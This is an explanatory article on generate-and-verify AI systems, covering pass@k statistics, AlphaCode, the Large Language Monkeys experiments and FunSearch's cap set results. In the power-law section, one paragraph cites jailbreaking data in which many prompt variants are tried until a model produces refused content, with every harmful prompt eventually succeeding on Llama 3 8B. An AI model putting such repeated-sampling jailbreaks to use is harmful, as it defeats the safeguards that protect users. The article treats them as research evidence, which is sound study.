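# Generate-and-verify systems that extract discoveries from rare language model successes

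## How generating many attempts and checking them works

A generate-and-verify system uses a language model (a neural network trained to continue text) to generate many candidate solutions, checks each one automatically and keeps the few that pass. Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve use this method to improve computer programs, and several theorem provers use it to search for proofs. Researchers have used it to obtain results that no person had reached, sometimes with models that fail on almost every attempt.

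*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) describes the simplest version of the generate-and-verify loop. The model answers the same problem many times, starting from scratch each time, and a checker suited to the field then picks out an answer that works. Each complete output is called a sample, or attempt. The generator is the model, or mix of models, that proposes candidates. The evaluator is the automatic procedure that scores candidates or accepts or rejects them. A unit test, which runs code on a known input and compares the result with the correct one, is a simple evaluator. Samples differ because the model picks each next piece of text at random from a weighted list of options. Without this randomness, every sample would be the same, so generating more than one would not help.

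### Checking has to be much easier than finding

The method needs tasks whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. The difference can be large, as in an old puzzle where the goal is to place 2n points on an n × n grid so that no three lie on a straight line of any slope. Placing more than 2n is impossible because some row would then hold at least three.

Take the 4 × 4 grid, which calls for eight points. Eight points contain 56 groups of three, and three points lie on a line exactly when

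$$(x_2-x_1)(y_3-y_1)=(x_3-x_1)(y_2-y_1).$$

An evaluator works through the 56 groups and rejects the set at the first equality. A patient person could do this by hand. Finding a valid set is harder. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight of the sixteen cells, and only 11 of them are valid, according to OEIS's *No-3-in-line problem on n X n grid*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. A generator that picks eight cells at random succeeds about once in 1,170 attempts.

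On a chessboard, the puzzle requires 16 points, so the check covers 560 groups of three, ten times as many as before. The encyclopedia entry lists 380 valid sets, out of roughly 490 trillion possible ones, so a blind guess succeeds about once in 1.3 trillion attempts, a billion times less often than before.

A generator can do much better than blind guessing. Any valid set on the chessboard has exactly two points in every row and every column. A generator that always puts two points in each row succeeds about once in a billion attempts, and one that also puts two in each column succeeds about once in 490,000. The second generator succeeds more than two million times as often as blind guessing, but a single attempt won't reveal this because it will almost certainly fail with any of the three methods.

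Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, call this difference the generator-verifier gap. The idea is older than language models. Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, point out that being hard to solve but easy to check is the hallmark of NP-hard problems, a large class with no known fast general method. *The Future of Facts* (2026) adds a parallel from psychology, where people recognise a fact more easily than they recall it. The phrase also has a second meaning. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), the gap is the loss when a model produces a correct answer but nobody can tell which of its answers is correct.

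That loss matters wherever a good evaluator is missing. Brown and colleagues distinguish coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample is right, from precision, the ability to pick out the right sample. Proof checkers and unit tests largely provide precision, but no such tool exists for mathematical word problems, let alone for essays or business plans. One fallback is to have a model check the samples. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models graded the steps of their own solutions to hard open-ended mathematics problems, and their judgements were right more consistently than the steps themselves. This is mildly encouraging, though a yes-or-no judgement is far more likely to be right by luck than a step in a proof.

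A formal check is reliable only if the program that runs it is correct, and a false positive, a wrong candidate that the evaluator accepts, can spoil a whole search. In *Certified computations on no-three-in-line problems*, Kudriashov (2026) guards against false positives by rechecking every point set with a second program that shares no code with the search. Kudriashov first confirmed that this second program rejects a deliberately corrupted set.

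A check of this kind can confirm a proposed solution, but a search that finds no solution does not prove that none exists. Prellberg (2026), in *Constraint Satisfaction Programming for the No-three-in-line Problem*, used a conventional solver, with no language model, to complete the list of full solutions for every grid up to 60 × 60. That left 61 × 61 as the smallest grid with an unknown answer. Any proposed solution would have 122 points and 295,240 groups of three, which an ordinary computer can check almost at once.

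### From one attempt to many

The single-attempt success rate, or pass@1, is the probability that one sample solves the task. Benchmark reports usually average it over a set of tasks. Pass@k, also called coverage, is the share of tasks that at least one of k samples solves, assuming that someone can recognise a correct sample.

For a single task the two are easy to connect. Let p be the probability that one sample is correct. One sample fails with probability 1 − p. If the samples are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, and at least one succeeds in every other case:

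$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

Suppose each attempt has a probability p = 0.001 of success. A hundred attempts give about a 10% chance of at least one success, 1,000 give 63%, and about 3,000 give 95%. More generally, when p is small, 1/p attempts give about a 63% chance and 3/p give about 95%. Even after 3,000 failures in a row, a success rate of one in a thousand is still just plausible, because a run of failures that long would happen about 5% of the time.

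*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) compared the formula with data from the Pythia models, a family of small open models, on 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. On each problem, the chance of every attempt failing fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) notes that this assumption holds when the samples are separate completions of the same prompt. It fails when the context for later attempts includes earlier ones.

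Estimating pass@k from data takes some care. The usual method comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex models. They drew n = 200 samples per task, counted the c correct ones, and computed

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

which is the chance that k samples picked at random from the n include at least one correct one. Putting the observed success rate straight into the one-task formula looks equivalent, but Chen and colleagues show that it gives answers that are too low on average. There is a hard limit here as well: *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that no unbiased estimate of pass@k exists with fewer than k samples. Someone who has run each task once has measured the average pass@1 and has no such estimate for any larger k.

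### What an average hides

Benchmark scores are averages over tasks, and the same average can come from very different sets of success rates. Here are three ways for a model to score 1% on a benchmark of 100 tasks:

| Success rates | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task always succeeds, 99 never do | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Ten tasks succeed 10% of the time, 90 never do | 1% | 6.5% | 10% |
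| Every task succeeds 1% of the time | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |

More sampling wastes money in the first case, but in the last case it turns a nearly useless model into one that solves most of the benchmark. A single run over the 100 tasks can produce one success and 99 failures in both cases. A second run would help tell them apart, because the same task would succeed again in the first case, while in the last case it would probably be a different task, or none.

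Real tasks vary this much even within one benchmark. Chen and colleagues show three programming problems on which Codex's single-sample success rates were 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Ten samples almost guarantee a solution to the first, but give an 84% chance on the second and only 5% on the third, for an average of 63%. Averaging the three rates first, to 36%, and then applying the formula would give 99%. Schaeffer and colleagues make the general point that once k is large, further gains depend on how many tasks have success rates close to zero, which the average says little about. A finite sample can't fully measure those rates either. With 200 samples per task, a success rate of one in 10,000 will usually produce no successes, just as a rate of zero would.

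The best temperature (the setting that controls how random the samples are) also depends on how many attempts the user plans to make. For one mid-sized Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 was best for pass@100, because more varied samples are more likely to include a correct one. A model tuned for its best single answer may therefore be poorly set up for search.

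### Keeping partial successes

In the method described so far, each attempt starts from scratch. Evolutionary search, used by FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, instead keeps the highest-scoring candidates and prompts the generator to improve or combine them. When a solution needs several separate ideas, this can take far fewer attempts.

Suppose a solution needs ten improvements, each of which the generator finds once in 100 samples. The chance of producing all ten in one sample is (1/100)^10, or 10^-20. At a billion samples a second, the expected wait is about 3,000 years. If the system instead saves each improvement when it appears and asks for the next one from there, the same generator needs 100 samples on average for each step and about 1,000 for the whole solution.

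Botta and colleagues prove, for a simple case, that checking partial attempts reduces the number of calls to the generator. Their generator writes a string of D binary digits by coin flips, one digit per call, and only the string of all zeros is acceptable. The expected number of calls is D · 2^D if the evaluator checks only finished strings, and 2D if it can check after every digit. For ten digits, that is 10,240 calls versus 20.

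Keeping partial improvements reduces the number of attempts needed only if each step raises the score, so that the evaluator can detect progress before the solution is complete. Botta and colleagues make a stronger assumption, that an ideal checker can always determine whether a partial string can still be extended to a valid one. Many tasks provide neither kind of feedback. If the ten improvements raise the score only when all ten are present, the evaluator cannot identify partial solutions worth keeping, and the chance of success is again 10^-20.

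A search can also reach a dead end by steadily raising its score. In the 4 × 4 puzzle, suppose the score is the number of points placed with no three in line. Placing points on the four central cells raises the score to four, one step at a time. But those four points block all twelve remaining cells, so no fifth point fits, although sets of eight exist. To reach a larger set, the search would first have to remove points and lower its score.

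In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) compared independent sampling with three evolutionary methods, which improve programs step by step, on five optimisation tasks. They gave both sides the same number of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. An evolutionary attempt used about six times as many tokens as a fresh sample, because the prompt has to include the current program and some of its predecessors. On four of the tasks, each evolutionary method won by 5% or less. On the fifth, the Heilbronn triangle problem, they won by 23% to 28%. This problem is a relative of the grid puzzle in which the smallest triangle formed by any three points has to be as large as possible. The researchers attribute the larger margins to the task's long improvement path, where editing a good program keeps producing better ones.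 The margins they report are probably too low, since the evolutionary runs were still improving when the comparison stopped.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) similarly reports that in every setting it covers, at least one of two simple methods matched or beat a purpose-built evolutionary system on the same budget. One was independent sampling. The other showed the model some earlier programs that had run successfully, so it already built on partial success in a modest way. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found that the best split of a budget between fresh starts and further improvement steps changed with the method, the task and the size of the budget. The ten-step calculation is therefore right about some tasks, but on many others a sixfold difference in price cancels most of the advantage.

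### From a low success rate to weak capability

Wang and colleagues' benchmark, HorizonMath, shows that a low score can include new results. It has 113 mathematical problems, most of them unsolved, each with an automatic check. Because of the expense, the models generally got one attempt per problem. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol Max, solved 13 problems, or 11.5%, and most models scored under 10%. Six of those 13 problems had no known solution. Two of the six answers improve on published bounds, and the other four are exact formulas that match high-precision numerical values. Experts in the relevant fields verified all six.

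A success is also not always a sign of ability. Brown and colleagues observe that any model that gives every possible text a probability above zero will solve every problem with unlimited samples. Blind guessing on the 4 × 4 grid needs only about 1,170 attempts, and it uses no geometry. Interpreting a success therefore depends on both the number of attempts allowed and how far the generator improves on chance.

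A low success rate on single attempts does not by itself show that a model has little capability at a task if the user can generate many samples and check them with a reliable evaluator that takes little compute. This common inference is reasonable when the user gets only one attempt or cannot recognise a correct answer among thousands of wrong ones.

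## Repeated independent sampling: AlphaCode and the Large Language Monkeys study

In 2022 DeepMind presented AlphaCode, a system that attempted programming contest problems by writing up to a million programs for each and submitting at most ten. A contest problem describes a task in ordinary prose and gives a few example inputs with their correct outputs. Contestants send their programs to a server, which runs them on hidden tests, and they receive penalties for wrong submissions.

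### From a million programs to ten submissions

AlphaCode's largest model had 41 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Li, Choi and colleagues trained it first on 715 gigabytes of public code and then on CodeContests, a collection of about 13,000 past contest problems (*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, 2022). To vary the samples, they requested half the programs in Python and half in C++, and put random topic tags and difficulty ratings in the prompts.

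AlphaCode then ran every program on the example tests and discarded the roughly 99% that failed. For the largest model, an average of 0.73% of programs passed, or about 7,300 out of a million. On roughly one problem in ten, no program passed.

Several thousand programs are still too many to submit, and many are the same algorithm written differently. A second model therefore wrote extra test inputs. The correct outputs were unknown, but two programs that give the same output on every input probably do the same thing. AlphaCode grouped the programs by their outputs and submitted one from each group, starting with the largest. Li and colleagues suggest that this order worked best because correct programs tend to behave alike, while programs can be wrong in many different ways.

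The researchers tested AlphaCode on ten contests from December 2021 on Codeforces, a programming competition website, each with more than 5,000 participants. Its average rank was in the top 54.3%, slightly below the middle. Its estimated rating of 1238 was higher than those of 72% of users who had competed in the previous six months. The rating compares better than the average rank, perhaps because strong programmers enter more contests.

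AlphaCode solved more problems with more samples, but each tenfold increase added only between 2.4 and 5.6 percentage points. On 117 problems newer than all the training data, the best version submitted ten programs per problem and solved 21.0% with 1,000 samples per problem, 26.2% with 10,000, 31.8% with 100,000 and 34.2% with a million. When the researchers skipped the filter and picked the ten programs at random, extra samples made no difference. Larger models gained more from each tenfold increase, so a better model could reach the same solve rate with far fewer samples.

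*A short comment on AlphaCode* argues that the number of samples needed probably grows exponentially with program length. If 20-line programs take a million samples, 200-line programs might take a million to the tenth power, or 10^60. That is a reasonable guess for a fixed model, but later models solved much harder problems with far fewer samples than AlphaCode used.

### The Large Language Monkeys experiments

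AlphaCode combined special training, mass sampling and a selection method, so its contest results don't show how much sampling contributes by itself. Brown and colleagues isolated it. They took existing models and drew up to 10,000 independent samples per problem on five task sets:

| Task set | Problems | A sample counts as correct if |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, grade-school word problems | 128 | its final answer matches the key |
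| MATH, harder word problems | 128 | its final answer matches the key |
| MiniF2F-MATH, formal mathematics | 130 | the proof checker Lean accepts its proof |
| CodeContests | 140 | its program passes all the tests |
| SWE-bench Lite, reported issues in real software | 300 | its change passes the project's tests |

The models ranged from Pythia-70M, with 70 million parameters, to Llama-3-70B, with 70 billion. SWE-bench Lite needs longer prompts than those models could take, so the researchers used DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct for it and limited the model to 250 attempts per issue. Each attempt was a whole session in which the model explored and edited the code with software tools.

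"Large Language Monkeys" calculates coverage by averaging Chen and colleagues' unbiased estimate over the problems. For each problem, the estimate is the share of all possible sets of k samples that include a correct one. Suppose one of five samples is correct and k is 2. Six of the ten possible pairs miss the correct sample, so the estimate is 40%. A simpler method puts the observed rate of one in five into the one-task formula and gives 36%, which is too low because the formula allows the same sample to fill both places in a pair. The error can be much larger at this study's scale. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, the unbiased estimate of pass@10,000 is 100% and the simpler one is 63%.

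When k equals the number of samples drawn, the averaged estimate is the share of problems with at least one correct sample. On CodeContests, Gemma-2B, a small Google model, went from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000, or 10 of the 140 problems. At a 0.02% success rate, only about 280 of its 1.4 million samples would have been correct. On MATH, the same increase in samples raised Pythia-160M's score from 0.27% to 57%.

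On SWE-bench Lite, coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The single-attempt record at the time was 43%, set by a system that combined two stronger models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This comparison favours repeated sampling, because the benchmark's own tests picked out the successful change from 250 candidates. A programmer would need equally good tests before fixing the bug, and weak tests can let wrong changes through.

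Repeated sampling was sometimes also cheaper. With the same software tools, five DeepSeek attempts per issue solved 29.62% of the issues for $10.80 in total, while one Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempt per issue solved 26.70% for $51. With computation held fixed, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model beat the 70-billion-parameter one on the three mathematics sets, but the larger model was almost always better on CodeContests.

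### Why coverage follows a power law

Brown and colleagues found that a simple formula often describes how coverage c grows with the number of samples k:

$$\log c\approx ak^b,\qquad\text{so}\qquad c\approx\exp(ak^b).$$

The constants a and b are both negative and differ between models and task sets. Coverage with one sample is exp(a), and b controls how quickly coverage rises with more samples. A curve through Pythia-160M's two results on MATH has a ≈ −5.91 and b ≈ −0.256, and gives coverage of about 16% at 100 samples and 36% at 1,000.

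The same curve gives nearly 4% at ten samples, which is impossible because ten samples can multiply a 0.27% success rate by at most ten. The formula is an approximation that works better for large k, and it fits some task sets poorly, notably MiniF2F-MATH. The similarity between coverage curves within a model family may be more useful. When the researchers plotted coverage against the logarithm of k, these curves had much the same shape, but some lay further to the right. A weaker model therefore needed a roughly constant multiple of a stronger model's samples to reach the same coverage.

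The chance of failing on any single problem falls exponentially with the number of samples, much faster than the power law for the whole benchmark. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the difference to the spread of success rates across problems. For example, if a benchmark has five equal groups of problems, which a model solves once in 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 attempts, its coverage is 15% with 10 samples per problem, 35% with 100, 55% with 1,000 and 75% with 10,000. Each group goes quickly from mostly unsolved to solved, but harder groups need more samples before this happens, so the average rises slowly and steadily.

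The exact result concerns problems with success rates p close to zero. Suppose the density of problems there is Cp^(b−1), where C is a constant and b is now positive. A problem with success rate p remains unsolved after k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k, which is close to e^(−kp) when p is small. Averaging over problems gives

$$\int_0^1(1-p)^k\,Cp^{b-1}\,dp\;\approx\;C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b},$$

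where Γ(b), the gamma function, is a fixed number for a given b. Once coverage is high, −log c is nearly equal to this unsolved share, which gives the power law. In effect, k attempts solve most problems with success rates well above 1/k and leave most of those well below it. If b is 1/4, halving the unsolved share takes 16 times as many samples. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse: under mild conditions, a power law at large k can arise only if success rates are spread in this way near zero.

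They found such a spread in the Pythia results on MATH and in data on jailbreaking, where a user tries many variants of a prompt until a model produces something it should refuse. Llama 3 8B was an exception. Every harmful prompt eventually succeeded on it within the sampling budget, so it had no group of very hard prompts, and its average success rate rose faster than a power law.

A coverage curve alone can't establish this explanation. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) derives a similar curve in two ways, from a mix of easy and difficult problems and from correlations between attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues' measurements on individual problems are therefore better evidence than the fit of the curve.

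Further training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256, because easy problems dominate pass@1 and hard ones determine the gains at large k. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the whole pass@k curve up to 256 samples.

### Choosing an answer without an evaluator

For the word problems in GSM8K and MATH, Brown and colleagues could measure coverage because they had the answer key. Someone with a new problem has no answer key and has to choose among conflicting answers. Brown and colleagues tried three common methods for choosing: taking the most frequent answer, taking the answer that a reward model (a model trained to score outputs) rated highest, and taking the most frequent answer after weighting each sample by its rating.

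On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000, which is all but two of the 128 problems. Over the same range, the accuracy of the selection method that improved most rose from 40.50% to 41.41%. With 10,000 samples, that method chose a wrong answer for over half of the problems even though the model had produced the right one.

Voting stalls when a wrong answer is more common than the right one. Suppose 5% of a model's samples give the right answer to a problem and 20% agree on the same wrong one. Ten samples include the right answer 40% of the time, and 100 samples do so more than 99% of the time. But drawing more samples also makes the wrong answer more likely to win the vote. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains that the limit of coverage depends on what the model can ever produce, while the limit of voting depends on whether its most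 common answer is correct.

A reward model could in principle spot a rare correct answer, so its failure here comes from poor scoring. The gap has persisted with newer methods. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), going from 8 to 16 samples raised coverage on a set of hard problems from 60.32% to 68.93%, while a method that used a trained verifier stayed at about 38% accuracy. More careful checking can help, though. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi had Gemini 1.5 Pro verify its own answers, and results kept improving as they scaled up both sampling and checking.

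### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Pythia-160M's rise to 57% on MATH is the most dramatic of these results and probably the least informative. A sample counts as correct if its final answer matches the key, and some answers recur often in MATH. In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2024) listed the most common answers in the training problems and guessed them in order, regardless of the question. On the same 128 test problems, 1,000 of these guesses covered 73%, more than any Pythia model did.

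They also read ten solutions with correct final answers from Pythia-12B, the largest model in the family, and found that the reasoning was wrong in nine. One problem was to find how far a cyclist had ridden when he met a friend. The model set up an equation unrelated to the question, solved it incorrectly and still got the right answer, five miles.

Stronger models rely less on lucky guesses. Llama-3-70B-Instruct covered 97% of the problems with 1,000 samples, but Yona and colleagues reached 91% with ten of the model's samples plus 990 guesses from the list. Most of the apparent benefit of heavy sampling therefore did not require the model.

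Brown and colleagues had also checked the reasoning of a different model on easier problems. They read 105 solutions by Llama-3-8B-Instruct that matched the GSM8K answer key and judged 96 of them sound. Of the 15 solutions to problems that the model solved at most 10% of the time, 11 were sound, and three of the other four came from a problem whose official answer was wrong. So a low success rate is not a sign that the occasional success is a fluke. How easily the answer can be guessed matters more. A working contest program can't be guessed from a list of common answers, and the Pythia models solved no CodeContests problems even with 10,000 samples per problem, so Gemma-2B's ten solved problems are better evidence of ability than Pythia-160M's 57%.

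One remedy is to have another model check the reasoning before a sample counts. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested this by deliberately damaging correct solutions. None of the three judge models reliably noticed the errors in reasoning. The two larger ones mostly responded to whether the reasoning and the final answer agreed, so they were more likely to pass a wrong answer when the wrong reasoning matched it.

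### What newer models do with the same method

Later contest systems needed fewer samples, but for some time they still had difficulty selecting the best programs. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how its model o1-ioi competed in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, and the system grouped and ranked them much as AlphaCode had done. With 50 submissions per problem, the limit for human contestants, it scored 213 points out of 600, whereas 50 random submissions would have averaged 156. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold medal threshold, which shows that the model had written programs good enough for gold but the system had failed to select them under the lower limit.

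OpenAI later gave the same problems to a newer model, o3, and drew about 1,000 samples for each. It submitted the 50 samples per problem that had used the most computation, with no grouping or trained ranking, and scored 395.64. The model often tested its own work within a sample, for example by writing a slow but simple program and comparing its outputs with those of a faster one. So a single o3 sample could include some of the checking that AlphaCode's designers had built around their model.

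By 2026, AI systems were beating the best human contestants in programming competitions. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports a score of 535.4 out of 600 at IOI 2026, under the same time and submission limits as the contestants. The best human scored 498.27. In July 2026, an OpenAI system solved all five algorithm problems at the AtCoder World Tour Finals, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). That same month, systems from Huawei and Xiaohongshu achieved the first perfect AI scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, whose problems are far harder than those in MATH, according to ABC Color's *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026).

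Search still adds a great deal to smaller models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025), Samadi, Ficek and colleagues reached gold level on the IOI 2025 problems with gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, by sampling many solutions and grouping them by behaviour. Ginsburg reports that extra training raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score on the same contest from 130 to 291. A search that generated, evaluated and refined programs then raised it to 468, above the 438.3 points required for gold.

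## FunSearch: evolving short programs for the cap set problem

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, replaces AlphaCode's independent sampling with evolutionary search. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) used it to find larger solutions than any previously known to the cap set problem, a well-known problem in pure mathematics. Their language model was Codey, a version of Google's PaLM 2 with extra training on code. They chose it because it was faster than models that write better programs.

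### The cap set problem

A cap set is a set of grid points with no three on a line. The cap set problem resembles the no-three-in-line puzzle, except that lines wrap around the edges of the grid. In two dimensions, the grid has nine points, whose coordinates are 0, 1 or 2. Arithmetic also wraps around, so 3 counts as 0. Three different points lie on a line exactly when their first coordinates add up to 0 and their second coordinates do too. For example, (0,1), (1,2) and (2,0) form a line because both sums are 3.

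The points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. Any two points determine the third point on their line, and the six pairs here rule out all five remaining points. For example, (0,1) and (1,0) rule out (2,2). No cap set in two dimensions has more than four points.

Each extra dimension adds a coordinate and triples the number of points. The largest cap sets in dimensions one to six have 2, 4, 9, 20, 45 and 112 points, and nobody knows the exact maximum in higher dimensions. Dimension 8 has 6,561 points, far too many to try every subset, but checking a proposed set is easy. A set of 512 points has 130,816 pairs, and the checker only has to confirm that the third point on each pair's line is not in the set.

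### How FunSearch works

In FunSearch, the model rewrites only a priority function, which takes a point and returns a number, instead of listing points itself. The researchers wrote the rest of the program, which ranks all the points with this function and adds the highest-ranked one to the set. The program then removes every point that would complete a line, and repeats these steps until no points are left. The result is a cap set whatever the ranking, so the evaluator only has to count its points.

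The first priority function returns 0 for every point. The skeleton breaks ties by taking points in numerical order, so in two dimensions it picks the four points above. In eight dimensions it picks the 2^8 = 256 points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1, fewer than the 496 in the largest cap set known at the time.

From there, according to the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, each round has four steps:

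1. The system picks one of ten separate populations of programs, called islands, at random. It then picks two programs from that island, favouring high scores and, among programs with equal scores, short ones.
2. It writes a prompt with the lower-scoring program as "priority_v0", the other as "priority_v1", and the first line of an unwritten "priority_v2".
3. Codey completes the new function, four times for each prompt.
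4. An evaluator runs each result, with a limit of 30 seconds and 2 gigabytes of memory. It discards programs that fail and adds the rest to the same island with their scores.

FunSearch very strongly favors high-scoring programs. It first groups programs with the same scores, then picks a group with score s with probability proportional to exp(s/T). The temperature T starts at 0.1 and falls towards zero over 30,000 programs before it resets. If the score is the size of the cap set, one extra point makes a group at least e^10 (about 22,000) times as likely to be picked. Zhai, Wei and colleagues (2025), who built a later system for the same kind of search, *X-evolve*, warn that under such a rule one sudden high scorer can take more than 99% of the draws, and the search can then get stuck.

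The islands partly protect against this. Each one evolves by itself, so a dead end on one does not affect the others. Every four hours, the system deletes all programs on the five islands whose best programs score lowest. It then restarts each of these islands with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island.

### A larger cap set in eight dimensions

FunSearch's best program for dimension 8 builds a cap set of 512 points, 16 more than the previous record. In dimension 9, another program matches the existing record of 1,082.

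The researchers then worked out what the 512 points were. The first 128 selected had no zeros, the next 256 had four nonzero coordinates, and the last 128 had five. The code compared the second coordinate with the last, the third with the second-last, and the fourth with the third-last. From this, the researchers found that the set contains exactly 128 of the 256 points without zeros, those in which at least two of these pairs match. Using similar rules for the rest, they wrote out the whole set without the greedy procedure. It resembled the Hill cap, the 112-point set that is the largest possible in six dimensions.

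Three years later, *Large caps in $\mathbb{F}_3^9$ and $\mathbb{F}_3^{11}$* (Holden, 2026) showed exactly how FunSearch's cap set is related to the Hill cap. The construction copies 16 of the Hill cap's points eight times each and the other 96 four times each, which gives 128 + 384 = 512 points in eight dimensions. A change of coordinates turns this set into FunSearch's. So classical methods could have produced the record, although nobody had found it with them.

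As of November 2026, 512 is still the largest known cap set size in dimension 8, according to the table of records in Holden's paper. The paper also raises the record in dimension 9 to 1,104 with a cap set made of three layers, two of which are copies of FunSearch's 512-point set.

### A symmetry in the code

Mathematicians also want to know how fast the largest cap sets grow as dimensions are added. If c_n is the size of the largest cap set in n dimensions, the capacity is

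$$C=\sup_n c_n^{1/n}.$$

Any cap set gives a lower bound on C, because copies of it combine into cap sets in higher dimensions. The four-point cap set in two dimensions gives 2, and the Hill cap gives the sixth root of 112, about 2.196. FunSearch's 512-point cap set gives only 2.181, so it does not improve the lower bound. The best lower bounds come from much larger cap sets. *New Lower Bounds for Cap Sets* (Tyrrell, 2022) obtained 2.2180 from one in 56,232 dimensions. The upper bound is much higher, at about 2.755.

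Researchers construct such a set without listing its points individually. They look for an admissible set, which specifies how to combine small cap sets into large ones. An admissible set consists of strings of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2. Every string has exactly w nonzero digits, and no two strings have them in the same w places. Any three strings must also have a position where their digits are 0, 1 and 2 in some order, or two zeros and a nonzero digit. A full-size admissible set has one string for every choice of w places, which is 792 strings for n = 12 and w = 7.

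FunSearch used a similar greedy skeleton to find a full-size set for n = 12 and w = 7, which raised the capacity bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The bound rose much more after the researchers read the program.

The researchers noticed that the program used a digit's position only through its remainder after division by 4, and compared each digit only with those four and eight places before it. The twelve digits therefore fell into four groups of three, and rotating the digits within a group did not change a string's priority. To make the pattern easier to see, they ran FunSearch again from this program with a modified score, which included a tiny penalty for each string outside the set that ranked above some member of it. This produced a longer program in which the groups were more obvious.

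A symmetric ranking does not guarantee a symmetric set, because the greedy procedure can skip some of the strings. The researchers checked the set and found that it was symmetric too. Fewer than 1% of full-size sets with n = 12 and w = 7 have this symmetry, yet all three runs that found a full-size set found a symmetric one. Romera-Paredes and colleagues suggest that FunSearch tends to find symmetric solutions because they take less code to describe.

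The researchers then rewrote the skeleton to consider only symmetric sets. For each group of three digits, the search now had to consider only seven of the 27 possible patterns, since the others were rotations of these or broke the rules. For n = 24, this cut the number of possible strings from 3^24, about 282 billion, to 7^8, about 5.8 million, before the skeleton removed those with the wrong number of nonzero digits. FunSearch found a set of 237,984 strings for n = 24 and w = 17, which raised the bound to 2.2202. The original search produced 0.0004 of the total gain of 0.0022, and searches restricted to a symmetry that people had spotted in its output produced the other 0.0018.

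FunSearch no longer holds the capacity record. Zhai and colleagues used the same symmetry with n = 27 to reach 2.2203. Lu (2026), in *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets*, cites Naslund's bound of 2.22175 and proves one above 2.2292. Lu's proof uses a recursive construction whose building blocks may contain lines, which earlier methods did not allow. Lu's bound improves on FunSearch's by about four times as much as FunSearch's improved on Tyrrell's.

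| Year | Lower bound on capacity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2.2180 | Tyrrell |
| 2023 | 2.2184 | FunSearch, before the symmetry |
| 2023 | 2.2202 | FunSearch, with the symmetry |
| 2025 | 2.2203 | Zhai and colleagues |
| 2026 | 2.22175 | Naslund |
| 2026 | 2.2292 | Lu |

### Rules for packing bins

The researchers also tried FunSearch on online bin packing, a practical problem in which items of different sizes arrive one at a time. Each item must immediately go into a bin of fixed capacity, and the aim is to use as few bins as possible. A common rule called best fit puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room for it. FunSearch started from best fit and evolved a function that scores the bins.

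All ten runs beat best fit. On test cases with 10,000 items, the evolved rules used on average 0.44% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.90% for best fit. Several of the rules fill a bin when the fit is very tight and otherwise choose one with plenty of space left, which avoids small gaps that no later item can fill. In one test collection, for example, every item is at least 20 units, so a gap of 18 or 19 units can never be filled.

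Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, accept that the rules work but question whether they amount to a discovery. They show that one published rule, a list of eleven conditions, is almost equivalent to a short instruction: choose the fullest bin that would have at most 7 units left or, if there is none, the first bin that would have more than 21. Most of the conditions have no effect. When they made the two thresholds adjustable, the resulting rule was simpler than FunSearch's, performed better and worked on more kinds of input. Another published rule was harder to understand because its last line subtracts the previous bin's score from each bin's score.

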